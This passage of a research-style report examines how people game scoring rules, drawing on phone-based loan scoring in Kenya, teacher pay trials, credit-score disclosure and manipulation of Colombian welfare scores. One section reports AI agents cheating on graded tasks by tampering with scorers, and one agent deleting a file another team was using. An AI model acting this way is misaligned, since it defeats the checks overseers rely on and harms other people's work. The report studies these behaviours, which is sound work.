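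They chose phones because many lenders in Kenya use machine learning on data from applicants' phones to decide on small loans. According to a 2018 estimate, 27 percent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Some borrowers study the lenders closely. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out how a lender approved loans, then took $30,000 in one day.

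### An app that paid people for how they used their phones

The researchers recruited 1,557 adults who owned a smartphone and could travel to the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi. Participants answered a survey about their income and other characteristics, took a short intelligence test and installed an app. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts, the battery level and which other apps they opened. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid cash instead.

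Each Wednesday, the app invited participants to opt in to that week's offer and showed the offer only to those who did, so an unattractive offer couldn't deter people from opting in. Participants still dropped out over time, and about 970 remained active in January 2020.

In control weeks, participants received a small fixed payment and didn't have to do anything, so the researchers could see how each person normally used their phone. In other weeks, the app paid for a single behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. A shilling was worth about one US cent. The researchers chose the behaviour and the rate at random, so people with high rates didn't differ systematically from people with low ones. A few rates were negative, so the participant started with a larger sum and lost some of it with each action.

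In the last eight weeks of the study, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted that they were a certain type of person, such as a high earner. A linear rule with at most three features determined the payment. Some participants saw only the offer. Others also saw the rule in plain words, with sliders to calculate what they would earn. One of the disclosed rules paid 200 shillings, plus 5 for every 10 calls made, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent and minus another 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening.

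Participants really made the extra calls and sent the extra texts, so this was gaming without misreporting. In an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) explain that they held focus groups to find the most effective ways to change each behaviour, and discussed such methods with every participant at enrolment. They wanted to imitate the long run, when people have had time to discover the easy tricks.

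### How a change in behaviour reveals its cost

The researchers assume the same cost as Hennessy and Goodhart, *ca*²/2 for *a* extra actions, so a user whom the app pays β cents per action adds β/*c* actions to their normal level. Because the researchers set β and observe the extra actions, they can calculate *c*. The cost covers everything that makes the change unattractive, including airtime, effort and the annoyance of friends who receive pointless messages.

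The payment rate is in cents per action and *c* is in cents per action squared, so dividing the payment rate by *c* gives a number of actions. The researchers estimate *c* at 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made.

| | Texts sent | Calls made |
|---|---|---|
| Cost parameter *c* | 0.035 | 0.48 |
| Extra actions per week at 1 cent each | 28.6 | 2.1 |
| Payment for them | 28.6 cents | 2.1 cents |
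| Cost to the user | 14.3 cents | 1.0 cent |
| Extra actions per week at 2 cents each | 57 | 4.2 |

The same payment therefore produces almost fourteen times as many extra texts as extra calls. If a scorer gave the two features equal weight, texting would account for nearly all the gaming.

These estimates are imprecise. In a simpler regression, an extra cent per text led to 24.5 more texts a week, with a standard error of 16.1, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to about 56 more texts. The researchers show responses for five behaviours, none of which is statistically significant by itself. But taken together, the responses to all the payments leave almost no doubt that people did more of what they were paid for (p < 0.001).

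The formula also implies that doubling the payment doubles the response. This was roughly true in the data, except that people seemed to respond less to negative rates. The researchers had few observations with negative rates, but the exception could matter, because many scoring rules give some features a negative weight.

### Cheap and expensive behaviours

In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) list the costs of 64 behaviours. These are some of the ones that people can count:

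| Behaviour | Cost parameter (cents per action squared) |
|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 |
| Text received | 0.037 |
| Text sent or received in the evening | 0.057 |
| Call made | 0.48 |
| Call received | 1.11 |
| Different person called during working hours | 1.70 |
| Different person texted | 5.45 |
| Different person from whom a text arrives | 6.04 |
| Plugging in the phone to charge | 9.39 |

Calls cost more to change than texts, and incoming calls cost more to change than outgoing ones, since somebody else has to place them. Received texts cost only slightly more to change than sent ones, perhaps because people reply to texts. Texting one more person costs over 150 times as much as sending one more text. A participant can send the same friend fifty messages, but has a limited number of people to text.

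Features that summarise a whole week were generally harder to change than simple counts. The parameter was 92 for day-to-day variation in a person's texting and almost 20,000 for the average length of evening calls in seconds. It was highest, at over 184 billion, for the percentage of time spent within half a kilometre of the Busara Center. The payments had no measurable effect on that percentage, and the estimation method also pushes uncertain estimates upwards, so the figure is not a literal price. The parameter also depends on the feature's unit, so a second of average call length can't be compared directly with a text.

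Paying for one behaviour sometimes changed another. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, participants sent about four more texts for each cent of payment, possibly to ask friends to ring them. The researchers could estimate few of these side effects precisely, so they left the effects out when designing their rules.

Some people also found gaming easier than others. The researchers multiply each person's predicted response by their gaming ability, so the response becomes gaming ability × β/*c*. People who described their technical skills as advanced responded about 9 percent more than the rest, but observable traits like this left most of the variation unexplained. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th, so if the person at the 10th added 20 texts for a given payment, the person at the 90th would add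 40.

This estimate depends partly on the researchers' judgement about how far to shrink individual estimates towards the average. They shrank them because phone use varies from week to week anyway, and a busy week can be mistaken for skill at gaming. They first chose an amount of shrinkage that made their new rules differ noticeably from standard ones, and mostly kept it after comparing the model with participants' behaviour.

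### Asking people what gaming would cost

An experiment like this is expensive, so the researchers also surveyed 158 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 13 experts in fields such as development economics and machine learning. In one question, they described a typical person who sends 55 texts a week and asked how many that person would send if paid 2 cents for each. The cost measured in the experiment implies 57 extra texts, or 112 in total.

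The researchers converted the answers into costs, which had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured costs. Respondents had some idea of which behaviours cost less, but greatly underestimated the differences. Among seven behaviours in the appendix, the most expensive has a measured cost about 100 times that of the cheapest, compared with only about one and a half times in the survey. Björkegren and colleagues report that respondents generally put costs too low, but the appendix doesn't give a unit for the survey figures, so ratios are safer to compare than levels.

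The conversion may partly explain this. The researchers divide the payment by each respondent's predicted change, then average the results. To avoid dividing by zero, they count "no change" as 0.001, so for the same payment, a respondent who predicts no change gets a cost 10,000 times as high as one who predicts ten extra texts. The average therefore depends mostly on how many respondents predicted no change.

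Even the rough survey costs helped in predicting income. In a simulation that used the measured costs to predict behaviour, a standard income rule had a typical error of $3.88 when disclosed. A rule designed with the survey costs reduced the error to $3.64, and one designed with the measured costs reduced it to $3.59. For a rule that predicted intelligence, the survey costs made almost no difference.

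### Designing a rule that anticipates gaming

The standard rules in the experiment came from LASSO, a form of regression that drops features that add little to the prediction. It looks for the weights that best predict the quality from people's normal behaviour. The researchers' own method takes the response into account:

1. Take a possible set of weights.
2. Use the measured costs to predict how each person would change their features under those weights.
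3. Calculate everyone's score from the changed features and compare it with their true quality.
4. Search for the weights that make the average squared difference as small as possible.

Each person's gaming ability is unknown, so step 2 draws it at random from the estimated distribution. The method needs a sample of people whose true quality is known, but it can then score others from their phone data alone.

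The two methods gave these rules for income. Weights are in cents per action, and the changes are what the formula β/*c* predicts for someone with a gaming ability of 1.

| Feature | Weight in the standard rule | Predicted change | Weight in the adjusted rule | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.625 | +1.3 | 0.542 | +1.1 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −11.3 | −0.107 | −3.1 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | +1.8 | 0 | 0 |
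| Evening texts | 0 | 0 | −0.121 | −2.1 |

The adjusted rule keeps most of the weight on calls, which are fairly expensive to change, and removes almost three quarters of the weight on texts sent. It drops texts received and uses evening texts instead, which cost somewhat more to change.

Multiplying each change by its weight gives the amount that gaming adds to the payment. For someone with a gaming ability of 1, this is about 5 cents under the standard rule and about 1 cent under the adjusted one. Such small amounts would hardly affect a rule whose typical error is $3.57 without gaming, yet the researchers' model predicts that disclosing the standard rule adds 13 cents to the error. Most of the predicted damage must therefore come from a few people with a much higher estimated gaming ability, which fits Frankel and Kartik's theory that differences in gaming ability cause the harm. When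 the researchers removed the unexplained differences between people from the model, it predicted the performance of disclosed rules no better than a model with no gaming.

A scorer could also drop the features that are easiest to game. The appendix reports a test of this that ran LASSO on only the half of the features that were harder to game. For income, the predicted error under disclosure was $3.60, almost as low as the adjusted rule's $3.59. For intelligence, the restricted rule did slightly worse than the standard one because it had lost useful features. Dropping easily gamed features can provide most of the benefit in some cases, but the scorer still has to know which features are easy to game.

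### Why retraining can fail

Many companies keep their rules secret and re-estimate them whenever predictions deteriorate. Björkegren and colleagues built a simulation to show how poorly this can work. In the simulation, the outcome depends mostly on the first of three features, which has a true weight of 3, and only slightly on the other two, which each have a weight of 0.1. The first feature is also the easiest to game. A random half of the users have ten times the gaming ability of the other half.

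| Rule | Weights on the three features | Squared error on the data used to fit it | Squared error once people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.01, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | −0.02, 2.84, −2.34 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 3.01, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Retrained three times | −0.02, 2.84, −2.34 | 1.89 | 1,488 |
| Adjusted for gaming | 0.29, 0.50, −0.01 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

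Under the original rule, less able gamers raise the first feature by about 3 units, which adds 9 points to their score. The more able half raise it by 30 units and gain 90 points. In the new data, the first feature mainly shows who is good at gaming, so the retrained rule gives it almost no weight and relies on the other two. People then game those instead. The first feature looks reliable again in the next round of data, so its weight goes back to 3. The rule still had not settled after 1,000 rounds.

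Each new rule fits the latest data well, so a scorer who checks only the fit gets no warning. The adjusted rule looks much worse on data from before anyone responded, but it is the only one in the table that works after people respond.

The swings happen because the scorer discards earlier data each time it retrains. If the simulated scorer instead retrains on all the data collected so far, the squared error falls from 1,491 to about 10 on the next attempt and eventually settles at 7.19, slightly above the adjusted rule's 6.86. This matches Frankel and Kartik's result that the weights at which re-estimation settles aren't the best ones. The scorer also has to make two rounds of very bad decisions to get there.

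The numbers in this example are deliberately extreme. When the researchers simulated retraining with the costs they had measured in Kenya, the retrained rule came close to the adjusted rule after about four rounds and then got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the rule ended up less accurate than it would have been without retraining.

### The effect of disclosing the rules

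In the last part of the experiment, each participant faced either a standard or an adjusted rule, and either saw the rule or didn't. The researchers measured how far each payment was from the one the participant's true characteristic called for. The target payment for income, for example, rose with the income the participant had reported at enrolment. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) across all eight characteristics, which included income, intelligence, marital status and technical skills.

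| | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Disclosed, as the model predicted | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Disclosed, as it turned out | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23 percent (standard error 5.9 percentage points). Switching from the secret standard rule to the disclosed adjusted rule would have increased error by only 9.3 percent (standard error 4.2 points). Disclosing the adjusted rule increased its own error by about 11 percent.

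Among disclosed rules, the adjusted ones had an error 51 cents lower (p = 0.021). Among secret ones, the difference was 7 cents and could easily be due to chance. For the income rule alone, the adjusted version had an error 19 cents lower under disclosure, but with only 90 and 74 weekly observations for the two versions, this wasn't statistically significant either.

The researchers estimated the costs partly from the same people they tested the rules on. Leaving out participants whom the app had earlier paid for the behaviours in question barely changed the result: the errors under disclosure were $4.68 and $4.11. The percentages differ between versions of the paper. A 2023 draft, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), put the loss from disclosure at 17 percent for the standard rule and 6 percent for the adjusted one. In all versions,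 the adjustment removed roughly 60 percent of the loss.

The model predicted the disclosed adjusted rule's error well but greatly overestimated the standard rule's. The researchers conclude that the method works by avoiding rules that are especially easy to game, and that a scorer may not need to measure the costs precisely.

People still tried to game the rules when they were secret. Under secret rules, only 38.5 percent of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4 percent under disclosed ones. When the app offered money for looking like a high earner without explaining how, participants sent about 12 more texts on average, although the rule deducted money for texts. Those who saw the rule sent about 17 fewer texts and made about 14 more calls. All of these estimates are imprecise, and the increase in calls is ten times what the measured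 cost implies, but they suggest that secrecy protected the rule mainly because people guessed wrong.

The features were poor predictors to begin with. Ten of them together explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income, and about as little for intelligence. Paying everyone the same amount would have increased the typical error for income by only about 5 cents. Because the phone data had little accuracy to lose, a lender with better features might see quite different effects.

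Some of the eight characteristics were much easier to predict because they measured phone use, such as the number of texts a participant sent in their first week. In the 2020 version, Björkegren and colleagues explained 76 percent of the variation in an index of phone activity. A good rule for predicting such a characteristic relies heavily on counts of calls and texts, which are easy to change. These characteristics may therefore account for much of the damage from disclosure.

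The researchers also favoured characteristics for which the standard and adjusted rules differed. They added this criterion after registering their study plan, and they acknowledge that it tends to select rules that are sensitive to gaming. The adjustment would probably help less on average for characteristics chosen at random.

### Small stakes, short offers and no way to improve

The researchers set payments at about the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, $4.80. Participants who saw the rules received between $3 and $4 a week on average, but they would have received most of that anyway. As the income rule shows, an ordinary participant could gain only cents by gaming.

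The rules were also linear, so every extra call added the same small amount. With a threshold, a few points can decide the whole loan, so people just below it might put in much more effort than anyone did in this experiment. The measured costs could help predict such behaviour, but only if the formula still holds for changes much larger than those the researchers observed.

Each offer lasted less than a week, so participants had little time to learn from each other and nobody had reason to build an app that sends texts automatically. Apps like that would make gaming easier, and a scorer who relied on the old measurements would then give too much weight to the wrong features. Participants also enrolled in person, so they couldn't copy the fraudster with 30 SIM cards, who created new records instead of changing the behaviour on one.

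The experiment gave participants no useful way to improve. The researchers recorded almost all of the characteristics at enrolment or in the first week and calculated the target payments from those records, so a participant who found a better job in December would still have had the same target. The model is simplified in the same way. In the 2020 version, Björkegren and colleagues note that it leaves out features that affect the quality being scored, so it doesn't cover a student who "games" a test by studying. The experiment therefore measured how hard it was for participants to send another text, but not how hard it was to earn more.

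## Experiments in which both gaming and improvement were possible

Participants in the Nairobi phone experiment could game the score but had no useful way to improve. Teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores can improve by teaching the subject better or game the score by coaching pupils in taking the test. Two randomised trials, one in Kenya and one in India, paid teachers this way and reached different conclusions. In both, the teachers are the users, the test scores are the features, and the underlying quality is how much the pupils learn.

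### Prizes for teachers in western Kenya

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied a programme that a Dutch charity, International Child Support, ran in 1998 and 1999. The trial covered 100 primary schools with below-average results for their districts, half of which were randomly chosen for the programme. Teachers won prizes if their school had one of the highest or most improved average scores on government exams, calculated across all pupils in grades 4 to 8. The prizes ranged from bed linen and a blanket worth $26 to a suit worth $51, or 21 to 43 percent of a month's salary, and 24 of the 50 schools won one.

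The charity didn't want teachers to push weak pupils out of school, so it counted every pupil enrolled at the start. A pupil who missed the exams got 15 out of 100 on each multiple-choice test, where guessing would earn about 25, and zero on the English test.

The programme schools were ahead of the comparison schools on this formula by 0.13 standard deviations in the first year and 0.22 in the second. (A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move a pupil from the 50th to the 54th percentile.) Some teachers apparently hadn't realised until the first award ceremony that absent pupils reduced their chance of a prize.

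Most of the gain came from getting more pupils to sit the exams. Pupils who sat them scored 38 on average, while the formula gave an absent pupil about 13, so each extra candidate added about 25 points to a school's total. Participation was 7 percentage points higher in the programme schools, which raised their average by about 1.8 points, or 0.14 standard deviations. Pupils who sat the exams in programme schools also scored about 1.7 points higher than those who sat them in comparison schools. Since only 59 percent of pupils sat the exams, this added 1 point to the average, or 0.08 standard deviations.

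The charity had designed the penalty to keep pupils in school, but the dropout rate didn't fall. Teachers avoided the penalty more easily by getting more of the pupils already enrolled to sit the exams. These pupils would otherwise have skipped them, perhaps because of the $2 fee. Sitting an exam teaches a pupil very little, so this part of the gain was gaming.

### Test preparation and lasting gains

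Either better teaching or better exam technique could have produced the higher marks. To find out which, the researchers looked at what teachers did and at how pupils performed on the charity's free exams, which didn't count towards the prizes.

| Second year of the programme | Programme schools minus comparison schools | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the government exams | +0.14 standard deviations | 0.07 |
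| Marks on the charity's exams | −0.02 standard deviations | 0.06 |
| Test preparation sessions offered | +7.4 percentage points | 3.4 |
| Teachers present at school | +0.2 percentage points | 2.7 |
| Pupils with homework the previous day | −0.8 percentage points | 4.5 |

Teachers in the comparison schools missed about a fifth of school days, and the prizes did not change that. Headmasters did report more preparation sessions, which teachers held in the evenings, at weekends and during holidays. This may have been a sensible choice, because a simple regression on the same schools suggested that extra sessions raised marks much more than extra attendance did, although the researchers had no experimental evidence of this.

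The pupils' answers also suggest coaching. Teachers in preparation sessions tell pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question blank, and a guess can earn marks without any knowledge. On the harder questions in the charity's English exam, the programme raised the share of correct answers by 3.6 percentage points for multiple-choice questions and 2.2 points for fill-in-the-blank questions. The difference was statistically significant, but only four of the 74 questions were multiple choice, so the evidence is limited. The largest gains over the two years were in geography, history and Christian religion, which Glewwe and colleagues treat as a single subject that depends heavily on memorisation.

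Three quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the programme, but pupils' reports showed no difference.

Another way to separate gaming from improvement is to see what remains when the reward ends. As in the model by Huang and colleagues, a skill should last for a while, but users have to repeat gaming each time. In 2000, after the prizes had stopped, the lead on the formula fell to 0.03 standard deviations and the difference in exam participation disappeared. Marks on the government exams were still 0.08 standard deviations higher, with a standard error of 0.07. The researchers couldn't rule out that pupils had kept all of their gains or none of them, so this test separates gaming from improvement for participation but not for marks.

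Outright cheating seems to have been rare. At one school, teachers colluded with the exam monitors to help pupils cheat, and the charity disqualified the school for that year. Glewwe and colleagues looked for suspicious patterns of answers elsewhere and found little.

### Bonuses for teachers in Andhra Pradesh

The Indian trial, reported in *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2009), was larger and took place in government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh. According to a 2009 post of the same title on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, it covered 500 schools and about 55,000 pupils. Some schools offered bonuses to individual teachers, and others offered group bonuses for the whole school. Two further groups received extra resources without conditions, either a grant or an additional teacher, and a control group received nothing.

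The bonuses depended on how much pupils' scores improved on independently administered tests, and averaged 3 percent of annual pay. An earlier version of the study, *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries*, reports that pupils in the bonus schools outscored those in the control schools by 0.19 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.12 in language.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman checked in two ways whether pupils had really learned more. The tests contained "mechanical" questions, which pupils could answer by routine, and "conceptual" questions, which required understanding. Scores rose on both. Pupils in the bonus schools also did better in subjects for which teachers received no bonus.

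The second check, on unrewarded subjects, is more convincing. The conceptual questions seem to have been part of the tests that determined the bonuses, so teachers had some reason to prepare pupils for them. But a teacher who only wanted the money had no reason to spend time on an unrewarded subject. Real learning could plausibly spread to those subjects, because pupils who learn to read better in a language class can also follow a science lesson better.

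Glewwe and colleagues point out that some of the questions in the Indian trial were multiple choice, and that exam technique learned in preparation sessions might also have helped students with unfamiliar questions and other subjects. They note that Indian teachers responded much as Kenyan teachers did, holding more preparation sessions but not improving their attendance. The number of sessions therefore can't show by itself whether teachers were gaming, because extra sessions came with broader gains in India but not in Kenya.

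*Teacher Performance Pay*, a summary from PDEL, a research group at the University of California, San Diego, reports no difference in how many pupils left the schools and no evidence of harmful gaming. It also reports that the bonuses were three times as cost-effective as the extra resources.

Neither trial found that rewarding one task harmed results on the others, which can happen in Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model because the reward draws effort away from them. Unrewarded results improved in India and showed no clear change in Kenya. Teachers who are absent a fifth of the time may have enough slack to do more of one task without doing less of another.

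### What could explain the difference

The Indian bonuses averaged 3 percent of annual pay, which was probably more than the Kenyan prizes were worth. If all 24 winning schools in Kenya received an average prize, a teacher in the programme could expect about $18 worth of goods, or roughly 1.3 percent of annual pay.

Larger rewards can favour improvement when it costs more than gaming but is more likely to work. In the example using Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, a user 5 points short did best by improving, because gaming cost less but worked only half the time. If acceptance had been worth half as much, the user would have gained nothing by improving and 0.05 by gaming. Glewwe and colleagues similarly suggest that limited school-wide rewards lead teachers to take low-effort actions that raise their score on the formula, while strong individual rewards may lead them to invest in learning.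 They also warn that larger rewards could encourage cheating.

Who receives the bonus may matter as well. In a typical Kenyan school, about six teachers taught the upper grades. A teacher who taught better put in all the extra effort alone, but the school's average reflected the work of all six. In India, individual and group bonuses worked equally well in the first year, but individual bonuses did better after two years. Indian schools with group bonuses still raised scores, so group bonuses can't be the whole explanation.

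The Kenyan formula made it unusually easy to raise scores, since a pupil could score higher by guessing than by staying at home. The government exams were also mostly multiple choice and closely followed the format of the national leaving exam, for which teachers already held preparation sessions. Teachers have less to coach when a test asks unfamiliar conceptual questions.

The programme in Kenya was explicitly temporary, so teachers had little reason to develop skills that would take years to show. Glewwe and colleagues add that teacher training may differ between the two countries.

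Part of the difference may also be chance. The estimate for the charity's exams in Kenya is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.14 standard deviations to a gain of 0.11. The upper end is close to the early language gain in India, so the Kenyan trial doesn't rule out modest real learning.

### Showing borrowers their credit scores

Teachers in both trials worked towards a new reward. Borrowers already have a reason to want a good credit score, but many don't know theirs. The American student lender Sallie Mae made FICO scores available to its borrowers, and Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, tested whether telling borrowers that the scores were available changed how they managed their debts.

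The trial included more than 400,000 borrowers. Those in the treatment group received quarterly emails about logging on to the lender's website to view their scores, according to NBER's *Borrowers Aware of FICO Scores Are Less Likely to Be Over-due* (2019). The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, lists three versions of the email. One was a basic notice, another added that lenders use the score to decide on loans and rentals, and the third added that many of the reader's peers were improving their credit.

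After a year, borrowers in the treatment group were less likely to have a payment past due, and their scores were higher. In a February 2019 draft, Homonoff and colleagues attribute part of the rise in scores to the fall in overdue accounts. With so many borrowers, though, even a very small effect would be statistically significant.

In a survey of some of the borrowers, those who had received the emails were less likely to overestimate their scores, so some people may have started paying on time because they learned that their credit was worse than they thought. The emails could also have worked partly as reminders, since they sent people to the website of a company they owed money to.

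The researchers had the borrowers' credit reports, so they could see which features had changed. The score could have risen for reasons other than on-time payment, such as higher credit limits. Paying on time is very close to what a lender wants, so it is much more plausibly an improvement than a higher limit is. The borrowers who received the emails paid their debts more reliably, which gives little support to Mark Zandi's worry that scores lose their meaning when borrowers focus on them.

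The 2018 version also reports that borrowers in the treatment group were more likely to have at least one revolving credit account, such as a credit card. This change is harder to classify as gaming or improvement. Podimata gives opening a card as an example of an action that doesn't make a person more creditworthy. Some borrowers may have opened one to build a credit history, and others because they learned that they could get one.

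Late payments also count toward the score, and a borrower can avoid them with an unrecorded loan from a relative. The trial shows that people's payment records improved, and their habits probably did too, but it can't show that their finances improved.

### Choosing the wrong feature

Borrowers in the trial learned their scores, but they couldn't tell from a score how much each feature counted. Participants in the user study by Ebrahimi and colleagues had this information, and many still made poor choices.

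The researchers recruited 100 Americans online in September 2024. Each participant imagined helping a relative with a college application that an AI system would assess, and had ten hours to divide between a CV and a cover letter. Half of the groups had two more features, an interview and a LinkedIn profile. The first four hours on a feature added 5 points each, the next four added 2.5 points each, and any further hours added 1 point each. A bar chart showed the features' true weights, which were either similar or very unequal.

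| | Chose the best division with similar weights | Chose the best division with unequal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | 21 of 27 | 5 of 24 |
| Four features | 14 of 25 | 1 of 24 |

With two unequal features, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the CV and two on the cover letter, but participants on average spent about two hours too few on the CV. With four unequal features, they spent about four hours too few on the interview, which mattered most. Working on the LinkedIn profile was a waste of time in that version, but 18 of the 24 participants did so, perhaps because they didn't like to leave anything untouched.

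Such errors may not lower the score much. If the CV counted for 75 percent and the cover letter for 25 percent, the best plan would add 25 points to the total score, while spending six hours on the CV and four on the letter would add 23.75. The participants also had little reason to calculate carefully, since they received an hourly rate and the application was imaginary.

In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) compared advice from language models with theoretical predictions and found that the advice also spread effort more evenly than predicted. *Beyond Rational Illusion* builds biases of this kind into a method for training scoring rules. It uses prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge gains, losses and probabilities.

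The user study didn't separate gaming from improvement, because an hour on a CV could mean rewording it or doing something worth adding to it. But misjudging the weights can affect whether people game or improve. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, where cheating adds 3 points an hour, students do better by cheating if the test has a weight of 75 percent, but a student who thinks the weight is only 60 percent will study instead. If the scorer gives an improvement feature more weight to reward it, underestimating that weight makes users improve less.

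### AI agents on automatically graded tasks

Automatic checks also grade AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and some agents cheat to pass. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In results from December 2026, this ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). For example, one agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. In experiments by Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round after learning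 that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 94 percent did so after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Unlike a student, who can spend months learning algebra and keep the knowledge, an agent normally can't improve its abilities during a test, so it can only do the task with the abilities it has or fake the result. A low cheating rate therefore shows that an agent did the work or failed honestly, not that the test made it more capable. The rates also reveal little about costs, because an agent doesn't give up evenings or wages to do a task properly, and its tendency to cheat comes largely from its training.

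### A second measure that carries no reward

A rewarded score can rise by the same amount whether users game it or improve, so to tell the two apart, an experiment needs a second, unrewarded measure of the same quality. The charity's exams provided one in Kenya, as did the subjects without bonuses in India. The credit trial had no equivalent, though researchers could, for example, have checked whether borrowers also paid bills that credit agencies don't record.

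The second measure has to be different enough that the same tricks don't work on it. In the first year of the Kenyan trial, the charity's exams were multiple choice like the government's, and the programme schools were about 0.05 standard deviations ahead on both. Even if those small gains had been statistically significant, they could have come from either exam technique or learning. The charity's exams became informative only in the second year, when it switched mostly to fill-in-the-blank questions.

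The second measure can't be too different from the rewarded one either. If teachers had taught their pupils more geography, an exam in English and mathematics might not have shown it. A gain on only the rewarded measure is evidence of gaming, but users may also have improved in a way the second measure didn't detect.

The experiment also has to be large enough to compare two gains, which is harder than detecting one. In the second year, the Kenyan programme schools were 0.14 standard deviations ahead on the government exams and 0.02 behind on the charity's exams, but Glewwe and colleagues note that the difference between the two estimates wasn't statistically significant. Their case for gaming therefore also relies on the preparation sessions, the pattern of answers and the unchanged attendance.

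Finally, the second measure has to stay unrewarded. Paying teachers for both exams might encourage better teaching, just as balanced weights encourage studying in Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom, but it would also give teachers a reason to coach pupils for both. The researchers would then need another exam to find out what the pupils had learned.

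## Records from welfare, credit, exam and hospital scores

Scores used in practice rarely come with a second, unrewarded measure like the charity's exams in Kenya. But their records cover far more people than most trials can, often span many years, and involve people who have a great deal to gain or lose.

In several of the best-studied cases, people recorded the data or marks by hand. Interviewers filled in Colombia's poverty questionnaire, teachers marked New York's school exams, and American hospitals chose the diagnosis codes that determine their payments. The incentive is the same as under a fully automatic score, because a fixed rule turns the record into a decision, so anyone who can change the record can change the decision. This may be an official or a teacher acting for the person being scored.

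### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s Colombia began to target welfare benefits with a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100. An interviewer asked each household about its housing, utilities, schooling, family members and income, and a computer program turned the answers into a score. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance, so families wanted a low score. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers.

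Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people from 1994 to 2003. In the early years, many residents believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and many local politicians held unusually many interviews before mayoral elections. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. In 1998, the distribution of scores showed a sharp drop at exactly 47, with far more people just below it than just above, and the drop grew in later years. In the published version, Camacho and Conover call the timing of the interviews strategic and the later behaviour corrupt.

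When the researchers recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched, so the false information must usually have been entered in the answers, not the final score. They then looked for families in the same municipality and month with almost identical answers. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. These people lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31, the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same data entry person. Once an official knew one set of answers that qualified, reusing it took almost no effort.

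Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97 percent of them scored below 47, compared with only half of respondents in a 1993 national survey.

Some households gamed the score themselves. Camacho and Conover mention stories of people who hid their possessions or borrowed children for the interview. But households acting alone wouldn't explain why the drop appeared just after officials learned the formula. The drop was also larger where mayoral races were closer, though only in the six months before the election. That fits the models, since an extra vote matters more to a politician in a close race.

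Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, roughly a third of the number who should have qualified. The estimate is rough and presumably relies on household surveys to show what an honest census would have found. If it is right, the search for copied answers caught at most 14 percent of the cases. An official who varied the answers a little would have escaped it. The records don't show how many of the three million were poor people whom the formula had wrongly excluded.

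In 2003 the government began a second census with new questions and a secret formula. Camacho and Conover cite a study by Martha Bottia and colleagues that documents manipulation by individuals in that census too, so secrecy did not end gaming.

### Bunching as a test for gaming

*Bunching* is a pile-up of users on the favourable side of a threshold, with too few on the other side. To use bunching as a test for gaming, researchers must estimate how the scores would be distributed if nobody had gamed them.

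Camacho and Conover checked several innocent explanations for the drop at 47. To test whether the formula produces more scores below 47 than above, they counted its roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump there. They also considered whether a recession in 1999 had made more families poor, but scores calculated from household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003, when respondents had nothing to gain, were smoothly distributed. The records also show no sign that municipalities interviewed poorer neighbourhoods later.

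New York's Regents exams allow a more precise test. Students needed at least 65 out of 100 in five core subjects to graduate, although 55 was enough for a lower diploma that the state was phasing out. For most of the 2000s, teachers at the students' own schools marked the exams. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, analysed 1.6 million exams that New York City students sat between 2004 and 2010. Their method has four steps:

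1. Count how many exams received each mark.
2. Set aside the marks around each threshold, such as 60 to 65 in mathematics, and fit a smooth curve to the rest.
3. Use the curve to estimate how many exams would have received each of the marks set aside.
4. Average the number of exams missing below the threshold and the number of extra exams at or just above it.

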